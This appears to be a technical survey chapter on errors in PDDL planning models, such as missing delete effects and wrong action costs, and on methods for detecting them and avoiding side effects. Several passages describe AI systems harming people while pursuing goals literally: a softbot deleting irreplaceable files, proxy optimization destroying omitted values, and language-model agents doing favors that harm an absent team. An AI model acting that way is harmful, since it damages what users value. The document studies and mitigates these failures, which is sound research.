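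Most of the additional bindings can never be used. Only packages and trucks are ever "at" anything, and they are only at locations, so the first two parameters must come from the 6 packages and trucks and the third from the 6 locations. That leaves 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 bindings that can become applicable, assuming that the trucks can reach every location and that the other actions keep their types.

| What the action loads | Number of bindings |
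|---|---|
| A package into a truck, as intended | 48 |
| A package into another package | 72 |
| A package into itself | 24 |
| A truck into a package | 48 |
| A truck into the other truck | 12 |
| A truck into itself | 12 |

When the same truck fills the first two parameters of the loading action, the two preconditions become the same fact, for instance "truck 1 at depot". The action deletes that fact and adds "truck 1 in truck 1", which leaves the truck without a location. Driving and unloading both require the truck to have a location, so neither the truck nor anything inside it can be used again.

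The flawed model allows a truck to be loaded into itself, which removes it from its location. This usually doesn't help a planner reach its goal, but it does when the goal is to clear the depot, written as "truck 1 not at depot". If the truck's tank is empty, the intended plan is to refuel it and drive it away. The planner can instead reach the goal with a single action, loading the truck into itself.

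Loading one truck into the other is useful only if a later action can unload it, which is impossible if the unload action accepts only packages. If unload also lacks type restrictions, one truck can carry the other. Suppose driving costs 10, loading and unloading cost 1 each, and both trucks have to go from the depot to the same city. Driving them separately costs 20, while loading one into the other, driving once and unloading costs 12.

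The reverse case, with a broad unload action and a strict load action, occurs in Logistics, a competition domain with trucks and airplanes. When Fox and Long ran their program on it, the program inferred types for unload that allowed trucks and airplanes as cargo, as well as packages. This does no harm as long as the initial state puts nothing but packages in vehicles, because the two load actions accept only packages.

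An ordinary precondition can also exclude some of the objects that a type would exclude. If load requires the receiving object to have free space, and only trucks ever have free space, packages can no longer serve as containers. The number of usable bindings falls from 216 to 72. Of these, 24 are still absurd because they load a truck into itself or into the other truck.

### One object in two parameters

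Restoring the types rules out loading a truck into itself, since nothing is both a package and a truck. Types do not prevent the same object from filling two parameters of the same type, as when driving from one city to another or stacking one block on another.

In the correct Blocksworld model, the arm cannot stack block A on itself, because the action requires the arm to be holding A and A to be clear, and a held block is never clear. If the modeler drops "clear" from the stack action, the arm can place A on A, leaving the block resting only on itself. The usual remedy is a precondition that the two parameters differ, written (not (= ?x ?y)). According to Linköping University, many planners that support equality accept this form even if they allow no other negation.

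Wickler describes a more general filter, which skips every ground action that adds and deletes the same fact. It catches the block stacked on itself, which adds and deletes "A clear", but not the truck loaded into itself, which deletes "truck 1 at depot" and adds a different fact. The filter can also remove a needed action. Wickler's example is an aircraft flying a holding pattern, which ends where it began but uses fuel.

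Without such a filter, repeated objects can also break the translation of negative preconditions described in the previous section. If an action adds and deletes "location occupied", the translated action deletes both "occupied" and "not occupied" and then adds both, so the two facts are true together. Wickler points out that this could make a planner unsound.

### One name for unlike objects

The absurd uses of load are possible because packages and trucks share the predicate "at". If the model used "package-at" for packages and "truck-at" for trucks, only the 48 intended bindings could become applicable, even without types. Sharing a predicate is convenient because it can describe the position of any object, but if an action's preconditions require only that objects be "at" a place, trucks and packages can fill each other's roles.

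The same problem arises when blocks can stand on each other or on a table, and the model treats the table as another object. A set of Blocksworld actions from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, includes an explicit condition that the object the arm puts down on the table is not the table itself.

Two tools that accompany the validator VAL can help a modeler find such cases. One analyzes how a model uses its predicates, including whether different kinds of objects share a predicate. The other lists the ground actions. Linköping University shows this second tool's output for an untyped version of the Wumpus world, a game in which an agent looks for gold in a grid that also contains a monster. The list includes actions that move the gold, the monster and one of the grid squares. These actions may not all be applicable, but the list shows the modeler which parameters lack a type.

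### What Wickler found in competition domains

Wickler wrote a program that derives types from the actions alone, so that modelers can compare these with the types they declared. The program sorts every argument position of every predicate, such as the first position of "at", into groups. If an action uses the same variable in two positions, the program puts both in the same group. After it has processed all the actions, each group counts as a type.

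In Dock Worker Robots, which has explicit types, the program found five groups that matched the declared robots, piles, locations, cranes and containers. Wickler then applied it to six domains from the international planning competition: Movie, Gripper, Logistics, Mystery, Mprime and Grid. These domains express types through preconditions, so Wickler had to judge the results by hand. The program derived three to five types for each domain, which seemed consistent with what the domain authors intended. In Movie, every predicate had its own type, which Wickler considered appropriate for such a simple domain.

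In the Logistics domain, packages, trucks and airplanes all appear as the first argument of the predicate "at", so Wickler's method must assign them to the same type, even though the domain's preconditions distinguish them. Fox and Long's program, which also considers how each object can change, divided the objects in one Logistics problem into six types, with separate types for packages, trucks and airplanes.

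Wickler also looked for actions that add and delete the same fact whatever objects fill their parameters, which would indicate a modeling mistake, and found none. A search for pairs of actions that undo each other revealed that Logistics has separate load actions for trucks and airplanes. Their effects are identical, and they differ only in the precondition that the receiving object is a truck or an airplane. The same is true of the two unload actions. Wickler notes that merging the two load actions and merging the two unload actions would leave the reachable states unchanged. Widening the type from "truck" to "vehicle" is therefore harmless, but widening it to "object" would allow packages inside packages.

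The findings are weak evidence of how often competition domains lack other preconditions, because six domains are a small sample and derived types reveal only some mistakes. For example, if a modeler removes "clear" from the preconditions of pick-up, the program still derives a single type, block, as it does for the correct model. Fox and Long found flaws in some published benchmark domains with their own program, but they describe a similar limit. Their program can show a modeler that packages are among the things that fly, but it cannot enforce a distinction that the modeler never wrote down.

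## Missing delete effects

An action a is missing a delete effect when its intended delete effects, del*(a), include a fact that its written delete effects, del(a), lack. Because of the persistence assumption, that fact stays true after the action, and later actions can still use it. (This section assumes that the model has such a fact. The next section covers changes for which it has none.)

An action with a missing delete effect can work exactly as intended, and the impossible step comes later in the plan, often in an action that the modeler described correctly. This differs from a missing precondition, where the incorrectly described action is itself the impossible step, as when the arm picks up a block from under a tower.

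### A truck in two places

A truck that holds one package has to move n packages from a depot to a customer. It starts at the depot, empty. A correct model needs three actions:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?a ?b - place)
  :precondition (truck-at ?a)
  :effect (and (truck-at ?b) (not (truck-at ?a))))

(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?a - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?a) (truck-at ?a) (empty))
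  :effect (and (in-truck ?p) (not (at ?p ?a)) (not (empty))))

(:action unload
  :parameters (?p - package ?a - place)
  :precondition (and (in-truck ?p) (truck-at ?a))
  :effect (and (at ?p ?a) (empty) (not (in-truck ?p))))
```

Suppose the modeler forgets "(not (truck-at ?a))" in the drive action. After driving to the customer, the truck is at the customer and also still at the depot. For two packages, A and B, these are optimal plans in the two models:

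| Step | Intended model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load A at the depot | Load A at the depot |
| 2 | Drive to the customer | Drive to the customer |
| 3 | Unload A at the customer | Unload A at the customer |
| 4 | Drive to the depot | Load B at the depot |
| 5 | Load B at the depot | Unload B at the customer |
| 6 | Drive to the customer | |
| 7 | Unload B at the customer | |

In the intended model, delivering n packages takes n loads, n unloads, n drives to the customer and n − 1 drives back, for a total of 4n − 1 actions. In the flawed model, the truck drives only once, so the total is 2n + 1. This is the minimum, because every package must be loaded and unloaded and the truck must reach the customer at least once. For ten packages, the plan has 39 actions in the intended model and 21 in the flawed one.

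For one package, both formulas give 3, and the plans are the same. A modeler who tests the domain with a single delivery will therefore see a correct plan. Requiring the truck to finish at the depot would expose the error. The intended plan then takes four actions, but the flawed one still takes three, because the flawed model still records the truck at the depot after it drives away.

In the flawed model, the truck is still at every location it has visited. With more customers, a planner that minimizes driving therefore looks for the set of roads that connects all the places with the least total driving, instead of a route that a truck could follow.

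### Tracing the failure to its cause

When executed, the flawed plan fails at step 4, when the truck is at the customer and package B is at the depot. The test format that Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher use would mark "load B" as the first action that must fail, even though there is nothing wrong with the load action.

Adding a precondition to load would not help either. In the flawed model, the state just before "load B" is the same in both plans: the truck is empty and in both places, A is at the customer, and B is at the depot. Driving back to the depot changes nothing, because the truck is already there. Any new precondition that blocks "load B" in the flawed plan therefore blocks it in the intended plan too. A repair program that receives both plans has to change an effect, and restoring the forgotten delete effect is the only single edit that blocks the flawed plan and still allows the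 intended one.

Other repair programs start from a problem that has no solution. *PDDL Domain Repair* (Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that turns the unsolvable problem into a new planning problem with extra actions for inserting missing effects. A plan for the new problem reaches the original goal and lists the repairs. In the paper's example, picking up a block no longer results in holding it, so no tower can be built. Such a program doesn't help with the flawed truck problem, which already has a solution. A missing delete effect makes a problem unsolvable only if something requires the fact to be false, as with the alarm in the second section.

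### Four delete effects, four different results

The truck model has four delete effects, and forgetting each one has a different result:

| Forgotten delete effect | What the model then allows | Fewest actions for n packages | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One package per trip | 4n − 1 | 39 |
| Drive: the truck's old location | The truck is in several places | 2n + 1 | 21 |
| Load: "empty" | The truck holds any number of packages | 2n + 1 | 21 |
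| Unload: the package in the truck | An unloaded package is also still in the truck | 3n | 30 |
| Load: the package's old location | A loaded package is also still at the depot | 4n − 1 | 39 |

The 3n plan is the hardest to foresee. The planner loads A at the depot and immediately unloads it there. This makes the truck "empty" again, although A is still inside, so the planner can load B as well. The truck then delivers both packages in one drive to the customer. Each package after the first adds one pointless unloading to the plan instead of two drives.

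The omission in the last row does not shorten the plan for this goal. It would matter if the goal required the same package to be at both the depot and the customer at once, which should be impossible.

### Broken invariants

A state invariant is a property that holds in every state reachable from the initial state. In the correct truck model, the truck is always in exactly one place. This is true at the start, and it stays true because driving removes one location and adds another. The other two actions leave the truck where it is. "Truck at depot" and "truck at customer" are therefore mutually exclusive: they can never be true together. If drive is missing its delete effect, it adds a location without removing one, so this proof fails.

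Many planners look for invariants automatically. Helmert and Nebel's lecture *AI Planning* (2010) describes the usual method, which is to propose a candidate, try to prove that every action preserves it, and change the candidate if the proof fails. Such programs find only some of the useful invariants, but they tend to find the obvious ones, such as a truck having only one location at a time.

The planner Fast Downward uses invariants to store states compactly. Florian (2022) explains in the mailing-list thread *how to interpret the result of invariant_finder.py* that the planner counts how many facts in a group are true. If an action can raise the count, the planner rejects the group and tries adding more predicates. If the count starts at 1 and can never rise, the planner replaces the group with one variable that has a value for each fact. The correct truck model gets a single variable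 for the truck's location. In the flawed model, drive deletes nothing that could offset the new location, so no larger group works and each location needs its own true-or-false variable. A modeler can spot the mistake by inspecting the variables.

Fox and Long built their type-inference program to find invariants as well. It records which properties an object loses and gains in each action. When a truck exchanges one location for another, the program derives an invariant. If an object gains a property without losing one, the program treats the property as one that can accumulate and derives no invariant from it. For a problem from the Logistics domain, the output included the invariant that every truck is at exactly one location. If the drive action lacked its delete effect, the output would not include this invariant.

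The program could not treat every missing invariant as an error, because many properties do accumulate. For example, a depot can hold any number of packages. Someone therefore has to know which invariants to expect.

A modeler who does know these rules can write them down. Some planners translate a planning problem into a logical formula, and in 1998 Kautz and Selman added hand-written rules to such formulas to speed up the search. One of these rules, reproduced in the lecture notes *Non-HTN domain knowledge for SAT encodings*, is that a truck cannot be at two locations at the same step. In the flawed truck model, this rule would prevent the truck from ever driving, since driving would put it in two places. The planner would find no plan, and the modeler would have a reason to look for the error. According to *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, programs in 2025 could infer such rules,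 but none could change a model's actions to make them hold.

Wickler's search for actions that undo each other can serve as another check, because each action in such a pair must add exactly what the other deletes. Driving from the customer to the depot should undo driving from the depot to the customer, so it should delete "truck at customer". In the flawed model it deletes nothing, so the model fails the check if the modeler has declared driving reversible.

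### Supplies that never run out

These checks work less well for consumables. Suppose sending a letter requires a stamp and should use it up, but the modeler forgets to delete the stamp. One stamp is then enough for any number of letters.

If the model also has an action for buying stamps, the number of stamps can rise in both the correct and the flawed version. Neither version has an invariant that fixes this number, so no expected invariant is missing. Wickler's check doesn't apply either, because sending a letter has no reverse action.

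If nobody can buy stamps, the number of stamps never changes in the flawed model, which is an invariant it should not have. Fox and Long's program reports such constants, but a modeler could easily overlook this one because a line about five stamps would look much like the correct lines. For the Logistics problem, the program listed seven constants, all correct, including the number of airports (three) and the number of trucks (three).

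Wickler suggests letting modelers declare whether each predicate can change, so that a program can compare the declarations with the actions. This would catch the missing delete effect in the example where nobody can buy stamps, because no action in the flawed model changes the stamp predicate. It would miss the error if stamps were for sale, because buying them already changes the predicate.

### Ignoring delete effects on purpose

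As mentioned earlier, some planners estimate distances in a model without any delete effects, which researchers call the delete relaxation. Hoffmann writes h⁺(s) for the length of the shortest plan from state s to the goal in this model. At the start of the truck problem, h⁺ is 2n + 1, because the truck can load all n packages, drive once and unload them. The shortest plan in the flawed model, which lacks only one of the four delete effects, has the same length.

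The relaxation is harmless because the planner still builds the plan itself with the full model. For two packages, the values of h⁺ along the intended plan are as follows:

| Next action | Actions left | h⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| Load A | 7 | 5 |
| Drive to the customer | 6 | 4 |
| Unload A | 5 | 4 |
| Drive to the depot | 4 | 3 |
| Load B | 3 | 3 |
| Drive to the customer | 2 | 2 |
| Unload B | 1 | 1 |

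The estimate is too low at first because it leaves out the drive back to the depot. The plan still has to include that drive, because in the full model the truck is no longer at the depot after unloading A and must return before it can load B.

A poor estimate can still slow the search. Computing h⁺ exactly is NP-hard, so planners approximate it. Hoffmann also found that 6 of 30 benchmark domains contain states from which the goal is unreachable although the relaxed model has a plan. A planner may waste time searching from such a state, but this will not make it return an invalid plan.

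*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* describes a method that uses the relaxation differently.

The 2026 paper first generates whole candidate plans without considering deletions, then checks each one with deletions applied. This can miss plans that need an action only to delete a fact that would contradict a later step. When the check finds such a contradiction, the method looks for an action that deletes one of the conflicting facts and inserts that action before the failed step.

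Neither approach can restore a deletion that the full model lacks. Along the five-action plan from the flawed model, h⁺ is 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which is exactly the number of actions left. The estimate was too low for the correct model but is accurate for the flawed one, and it leads the search straight to a plan that no truck can carry out.

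## Side effects that the model leaves out

A side effect is a change that an action makes in the world and that the goal does not ask for. In an example from Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, a robot has to push a box across a room, and the box dirties a rug on the way. Suppose the route over the rug takes four pushes and the route around it takes six. An optimal planner may choose the rug for any of three reasons:

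- **Missing effect:** the model has the fact "rug clean", but pushing the box over the rug does not delete it.
- **Missing fact:** the model has no fact for the condition of the rug.
- **Missing objection:** pushing the box over the rug deletes "rug clean", but neither the goal nor the costs give the planner a reason to keep the rug clean.

Correcting an action's effects can help only if the model leaves one out. Suppose the goal includes "rug clean". If the model lacks the effect that deletes "rug clean", the rug still counts as clean after the box crosses it, so the planner returns the four-push plan. With that effect restored, the shortest valid plan is the six-push route.

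If the model lacks the fact itself, the action has nothing to delete, so the modeler has to add a predicate for the fact, its initial value, the delete effect, and a goal or cost that refers to the predicate. If the model lacks only a goal or cost that discourages the effect, the effect is already correct. Editing the effects on a fact that appears in no precondition, goal or cost cannot change which plans are valid or which have the lowest cost. A modeler who restores the delete effect but leaves the rug out of the goal and the costs will therefore get the same four-push plan as before.

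### Indirect consequences

Modelers easily miss an action's indirect effects. Researchers call the difficulty of representing and inferring these effects the ramification problem. *Ontology-based Representation and Reasoning on Process Models* (2014) defines indirect effects as those that are not listed in any action description but follow from general laws. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (2011) gives an example from programming. If two pointers refer to the same memory location, their values must be equal, so changing the value at one also changes the value at the other.

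A modeler can write a general law once instead of repeating its consequences in every action. But the law conflicts with the persistence assumption, which says that unmentioned facts stay the same, and it may have exceptions. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) discusses a suitcase with a loaded spring that opens it unless someone is holding it closed. Holding the suitcase closed is an action whose only effect is to prevent a change.

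PDDL partly solves this problem with derived predicates, which *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic (Extended Version)* (2025) describes. Actions change only the basic predicates. To find the derived facts, the planner starts with all of them false and applies the modeler's rules until nothing new follows. For example, one rule could be that a package in a truck is wherever the truck is. According to *Automated planning with ontologies under coherence update semantics (Extended Version)* (2025), if derived predicates are removed from a model, either the task or its plans must in general grow faster than any polynomial.

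*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* includes a proof that its method needs no list of indirect effects. The method infers them from an ontology, a formal collection of general laws. A derived fact disappears exactly when every set of stated facts supporting it has lost at least one member. If an action's effects contradict the ontology, the method reports the contradiction instead of silently repairing it.

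All these methods can supply a missing effect only if someone has written the law that implies it. They cannot derive "rug dirty" in a model with no such fact, and deriving it does not by itself make a planner avoid it.

### Weld and Etzioni's two constraints

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) addressed models that omit what the user would object to. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, which takes priority over human orders. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells a softbot, or software robot, to bring disk use below 90 percent, and it deletes irreplaceable LaTeX documents without first copying them to tape. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Both robots follow their orders literally, which researchers now call specification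 gaming.

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint that apply whatever the goal is. The stricter one, dont-disturb(C), forbids the planner to make C false. To protect files that have no backup, the user writes

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

Here f stands for any file, so every file must be on tape or still exist. Let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every j and every way θ of replacing the variables with objects,

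if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

where ⊨ means that the statement is true in that state. The planner must avoid new violations but need not repair old ones. If a user wants Al Gore's files to stay private and one of them is already public, the planner may leave that file as it is. This also means that no set of these constraints can be contradictory, because a plan that does nothing satisfies them all. Using dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P) together simply forbids any change to P.

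The planner enforces the constraints while it builds the plan. Before adding an action, it compares each effect with each constraint and works out when the effect would violate it. Deleting the file paper.tex violates the constraint above if paper.tex is not on tape. The planner then has four options:

- **Disavow:** add the action anyway, if its effect was already true in the initial state.
- **Confront:** if the effect occurs only under some condition, add a subgoal that this condition be false when the action takes place.
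- **Evade:** add a subgoal that prevents the violation, such as having the file on tape.
- **Refuse:** leave the action out and look for another way to reach the goal.

The planner cannot disavow the deletion, because the file exists at the start, and cannot confront it, because deleting a file always removes it. It must either back up the file or refuse to delete it. If no safe plan exists, it should not carry out the order.

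Each comparison takes time proportional to the number of effects times the length of the constraint. The change in total search time is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to examine, but a safe plan may be much longer, and the search may never end if no safe plan exists.

The weaker constraint, restore(C), allows a plan to make C false as long as C is true again at the end. With restore(compressed(f)), the softbot may uncompress old mail to search it but should compress it again afterwards. The user's goal overrides a restore constraint but not a dont-disturb constraint. The planner therefore finds a safe plan for the goal first, then adds cleanup actions, and abandons any cleanup that proves impossible.

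This order can leave a mess that the planner could have avoided. Suppose two actions would each achieve the goal, but the second makes a mess that no action can clean up. The planner may choose the second action because it ignores tidiness in the first phase. Weld and Etzioni had not run into this problem in the cases they examined, partly because most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible.

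For these constraints, Weld and Etzioni assume that the planner has complete and correct information about the initial state and that each action's description lists every change the action makes. They ban general laws, which they acknowledge sidesteps the ramification problem. If the description of the delete command omitted the file's disappearance, the planner would find no violation. As with the safety checks in the second section, the user must also know beforehand what needs protecting, and the model must include facts that can express it.

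In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied a similar constraint, a condition that must be false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to that condition. Learning these states often worked better than only discarding states in which the condition already holds.

### Preserving what other agents can do

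A planner can also avoid side effects that nobody has listed. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, began by counting every fact that a plan changes without the goal requiring it. They rewrote the planning problem to find a plan with the fewest such changes. Once the goal holds, a new action called "end" stops all ordinary actions, and the planner must then check off every fact outside the goal. Each changed fact adds a penalty of 1 when it is checked off. Unchanged facts and ordinary actions add no penalty, so the planner will add any number of actions to leave one more fact unchanged.

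Counting changed facts treats a broken vase and a moved chair alike unless someone assigns weights to the facts. Klassen and colleagues therefore also measured harm by what other agents can still do afterwards. A plan blocks another agent's goal if that agent could have achieved it from the initial state but no longer can. It blocks another agent's plan if that plan no longer works, even if the agent could reach the goal another way.

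In one test domain, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, which keeps animals away. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean at most three squares, and if it chooses them well, it blocks only one goal.

The other domains were adapted from three competition domains, Zenotravel, Floortile and Storage, chosen because their agents can interfere with each other. The table adds up the published results for the ten distinct problems. Blank cells are combinations with no reported result.

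| What the planner minimized | Facts changed | Plans blocked (of 52) | Goals blocked (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard planning) | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Facts changed | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Plans blocked | | 11 | |
| Goals blocked | | | 1 |

Changing fewer facts did little to help the other agents. In one Floortile problem, the new plan changed two facts instead of six but blocked a goal that the standard plan had left achievable. The evidence on goals is limited, because standard planning blocked any goals in only three of the ten problems.

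Standard planning took half a second or less per problem. The other methods took 5 to 97 seconds, not counting the time to rewrite the problem. Irrelevant objects made the other methods much slower. When Klassen and colleagues added two unused copies of each object to a Storage problem, the time to find a plan with the fewest changes rose from 7 to 164 seconds, while standard planning still took 0.4 seconds.

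The method for blocked goals needs a list of goals that others might have, and it considers only what they could do immediately after the plan ends. All three methods also need facts that distinguish a broken vase from an intact one. Klassen and colleagues suggest that classical planning research has overlooked side effects because handwritten models often have no symbols for them. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that the issue may become important for future planners. Models learned from data may include many more facts than a person would write down. Some side effects that a handwritten model would omit would then be in the model but not forbidden by the goal, and these methods can address that problem.

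### Learning about side effects after deployment

Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the designer did not foresee the damage. Their agents use Markov decision processes, in which an action can have several results with known probabilities. After deployment, the agent collects feedback on which actions cause harm in which states. A statistical model then estimates the penalty for situations the agent has not encountered, and the agent replans with these penalties.

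The assigned task keeps priority, but the user can allow some slack, meaning a limited loss of performance. The program finds the least slack that avoids all side effects by solving the task twice, the second time without any harmful actions, and taking the difference between the two solutions. For the box and the rug, that is 6 − 4 = 2 pushes. If the task can't be solved without harmful actions, some damage is unavoidable, and the user has to choose the slack.

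They tested this on 15 × 15 grids in two simulated domains. In one, an agent pushes a box over surfaces that it may damage slightly (a penalty of 5) or severely (10). In the other, a car splashes water if it drives through puddles at high speed, and the larger penalty applies if pedestrians are nearby. Driving slowly avoids the splash but costs 2 per move instead of 1.

After 500 queries about randomly chosen actions, the agent caused considerably less damage, whether a person gave exact penalties or only approved or rejected each action. Correcting the agent as it worked required fewer samples, but a person had to supervise it constantly. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave no information about states the demonstrator never visited. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a later method that chooses which feedback to ask for, and reports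 that it reduced side effects in four simulated domains.

The box-pushing agent had no fact for "rug dirty", but it could still learn to avoid dirtying the rug because its state included the type of surface under the box, and pushing the box on the rug incurred a penalty. A model can therefore omit the damage itself as long as it includes the conditions under which the damage occurs. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the state, the learning program could not distinguish pushing on the rug from pushing on bare floor, and the agent could no longer avoid the damage reliably.

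The second method works even then, because it changes the room instead of the model. A person watches examples of the agent's behavior and then changes the room, perhaps by covering the rug with a protective sheet or moving a vase into a corner. In a box-pushing test with 24 possible changes, watching at most five runs was enough to find a change that prevented the damage without altering the agent's route. The method requires someone who controls the surroundings and notices the harm. Both methods are for damage that is undesirable but not catastrophic.

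Feedback about consequences has also helped language-model agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports experiments in which agents did each other favors that could harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favors made the agents safer, but partly by making them cooperate less. An automatic check that reported errors caused by earlier actions cut the rate of harmful favors from 43.9 to 25.5 percent, while the overall rate of favors rose from 77.5 to 82.5 percent. When the report also identified the code responsible, the rate of harmful favors fell to 20.7 percent and the overall rate rose to 87 percent.

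### Objectives that omit something of value

If an objective leaves out something people care about, is harm inevitable? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain conditions it is. They describe the world by L attributes that a person values, and a robot receives a proxy, an objective that mentions only some of them. The theorem has these premises:

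- The person's utility U is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also strictly increases with every attribute.
- The proxy is continuous and strictly increases with each attribute it mentions.
- The robot optimizes completely, pushing the proxy toward its highest feasible value.
- For every utility level u, the feasible states with U(s) ≥ u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, going too far in any direction makes the state either impossible or undesirable.
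- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Optimizing the proxy eventually brings the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens because lowering an omitted attribute frees resources for one that the proxy includes. If the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

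Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can be negative and the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. If the proxy is the sum of the first two, the system ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a utility of 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would have given a utility of 20. The loss is modest because the omitted attributes cannot fall below 0.

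A finite planning task does not meet several of the premises. Its facts are either true or false, so the planner cannot give up a little of one thing to gain a little of another. Any state that satisfies the goal is good enough, so the planner has nothing more to gain once the package has arrived. The omitted facts also need not compete with the goal, since dirtying the rug helps the robot only if the rug is on the shortest route. Finally, there are finitely many states, so utility cannot fall below its value in the worst one.

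The worst state may still be very bad. An optimal planner will destroy anything the model doesn't protect if doing so lowers the plan's cost by even one unit. Whether it does depends on the problem, so the theorem does not show that harm is inevitable in classical planning.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a suitable proxy is safe if the robot keeps all omitted attributes constant, which resembles a dont-disturb constraint on every fact. They concede that this is hard when the attributes are numerous and unknown. They also propose having a person revise the proxy at regular intervals.

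A newer theorem by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, does not need continuous attributes. It gives a minimum for how much information a fixed objective must contain about what people want if a highly capable agent is to stay above a safety threshold V on average:

bits ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ q)

Here q is close to the value obtained by optimizing an objective chosen with no knowledge of what people want. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent could bring about any one outcome. With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits.

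This theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. But in planning, two final states that differ only in the position of a chair usually have nearly the same value. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which groups of outcomes share a value, and argue that the required information can still be enormous.

The size of p matters more for planning. When a modeler writes a goal for one known problem, at least one outcome is certain to be achievable, so p is 1 and the minimum in the example is only 2.3 bits. The minimum is higher if the modeler has to write a single objective for many future problems without knowing which outcomes will be achievable in each.

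## Wrong action costs

A planner that minimizes total cost will push the box around the rug only if dirtying the rug costs enough. Suppose each push costs 1 and the detour takes two extra pushes. A penalty of 1 for dirtying the rug leaves the route over it optimal, while a penalty of 3 makes the detour optimal. The model's facts and effects are correct in both cases, but the plan depends on the penalty the modeler chose.

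### How PDDL states costs

In PDDL, a cost is an effect. This action is one of two ways to deliver a parcel:

```
(:action send-by-courier
  :parameters (?p - parcel)
  :precondition (waiting ?p)
  :effect (and (delivered ?p) (not (waiting ?p))
               (increase (total-cost) 20)))
```

The last line adds 20 to a running total. The problem description starts this total at 0 and states the objective as (:metric minimize (total-cost)). According to the online guide Planning.wiki, this is the most common way to declare a metric. The rules for IPC-2008, the 2008 International Planning Competition, introduced a restricted version of it because the organizers did not expect every planner to support arbitrary numbers. An action may increase the total by a fixed amount or by a value from a table, such as the distance between two cities. A wrong number in the schema affects every ground action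 of that schema, rather than just one pair of cities as a wrong table entry would.

Under these rules, preconditions and goals cannot contain numbers, so an action's cost cannot affect whether the action is applicable. If M differs from M* only in its costs, then Π(M) = Π(M*). *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans* (Morales, Pozanco and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes between actions' preconditions and effects, which determine which plans are valid, and their costs, which determine how good each valid plan is.

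An error in action costs changes only the order of the valid plans, and sometimes not even that. A validator is therefore right to accept whatever the planner returns, and a repair program that relies on negative plans, meaning plans that should fail, has none to use. Doubling every cost keeps the plans in the same order, but adding 1 to every cost can reorder them because it adds more to long plans than to short ones. For example, a plan with three actions of cost 1 costs less than a plan with one action of cost 4, but after the addition the first costs 6 and the second costs 5.

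### One delivery problem, six mistakes

Suppose a company has ten parcels to deliver. Delivery costs 4 euros per parcel with its own driver and 20 euros with a courier. The table shows what an optimal planner does with the correct model and with six flawed ones.

| Mistake | Optimal plan in the written model | Cost in the model | True cost in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The driver takes all ten | 40 | 40 |
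| No increase for the courier | Ten couriers | 0 | 200 |
| No metric | Any mix of the two | 10 steps | 40 to 200 |
| Driver's cost in cents, courier's in euros | Ten couriers | 200 | 200 |
| "Maximize" instead of "minimize" | Ten couriers | 200 | 200 |
| Courier's cost entered as −20 | Ten couriers | −200 | 200 |
| Delivery optional, with a penalty of 3 per parcel | No deliveries | 30 | 0, and ten parcels still waiting |

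**A forgotten increase** makes an action free, because under the persistence assumption a total stays the same unless an action's effects change it. Each additional parcel then wastes another 16 euros. Rounding can also make an action free. According to the documentation page *PDDL support*, a current planner accepts only non-negative whole numbers as costs, so a modeler who rounds a cost of 0.4 down gets a free action. Multiplying all costs by 10 first would avoid this.

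**A forgotten metric** usually makes the planner minimize the number of actions. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2009) defines the cost of a plan in the classical setting as its number of actions. The driver and the courier each need one action per parcel here, so their plans cost the same. If the driver had to load and unload each parcel as separate actions, the courier's plan would always cost less. An action with no stated cost counts as 1 in a model without a metric and as 0 in a model with one, so an author who adds a metric to an old model must also add a cost to every action.

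Some planners ignore the metric even when the model includes one. In the *Plan Metrics* section of their PDDL2.1 paper, Fox and Long report that many planners in the 2002 competition used the metric only to score a finished plan. In the online question *metric total cost not minimized with metric ff*, a user of the planner Metric-FF describes a model with two actions that were identical except for their costs, 1 and 5. The planner chose the action with cost 5, but switched to the other when the user swapped their positions in the file.

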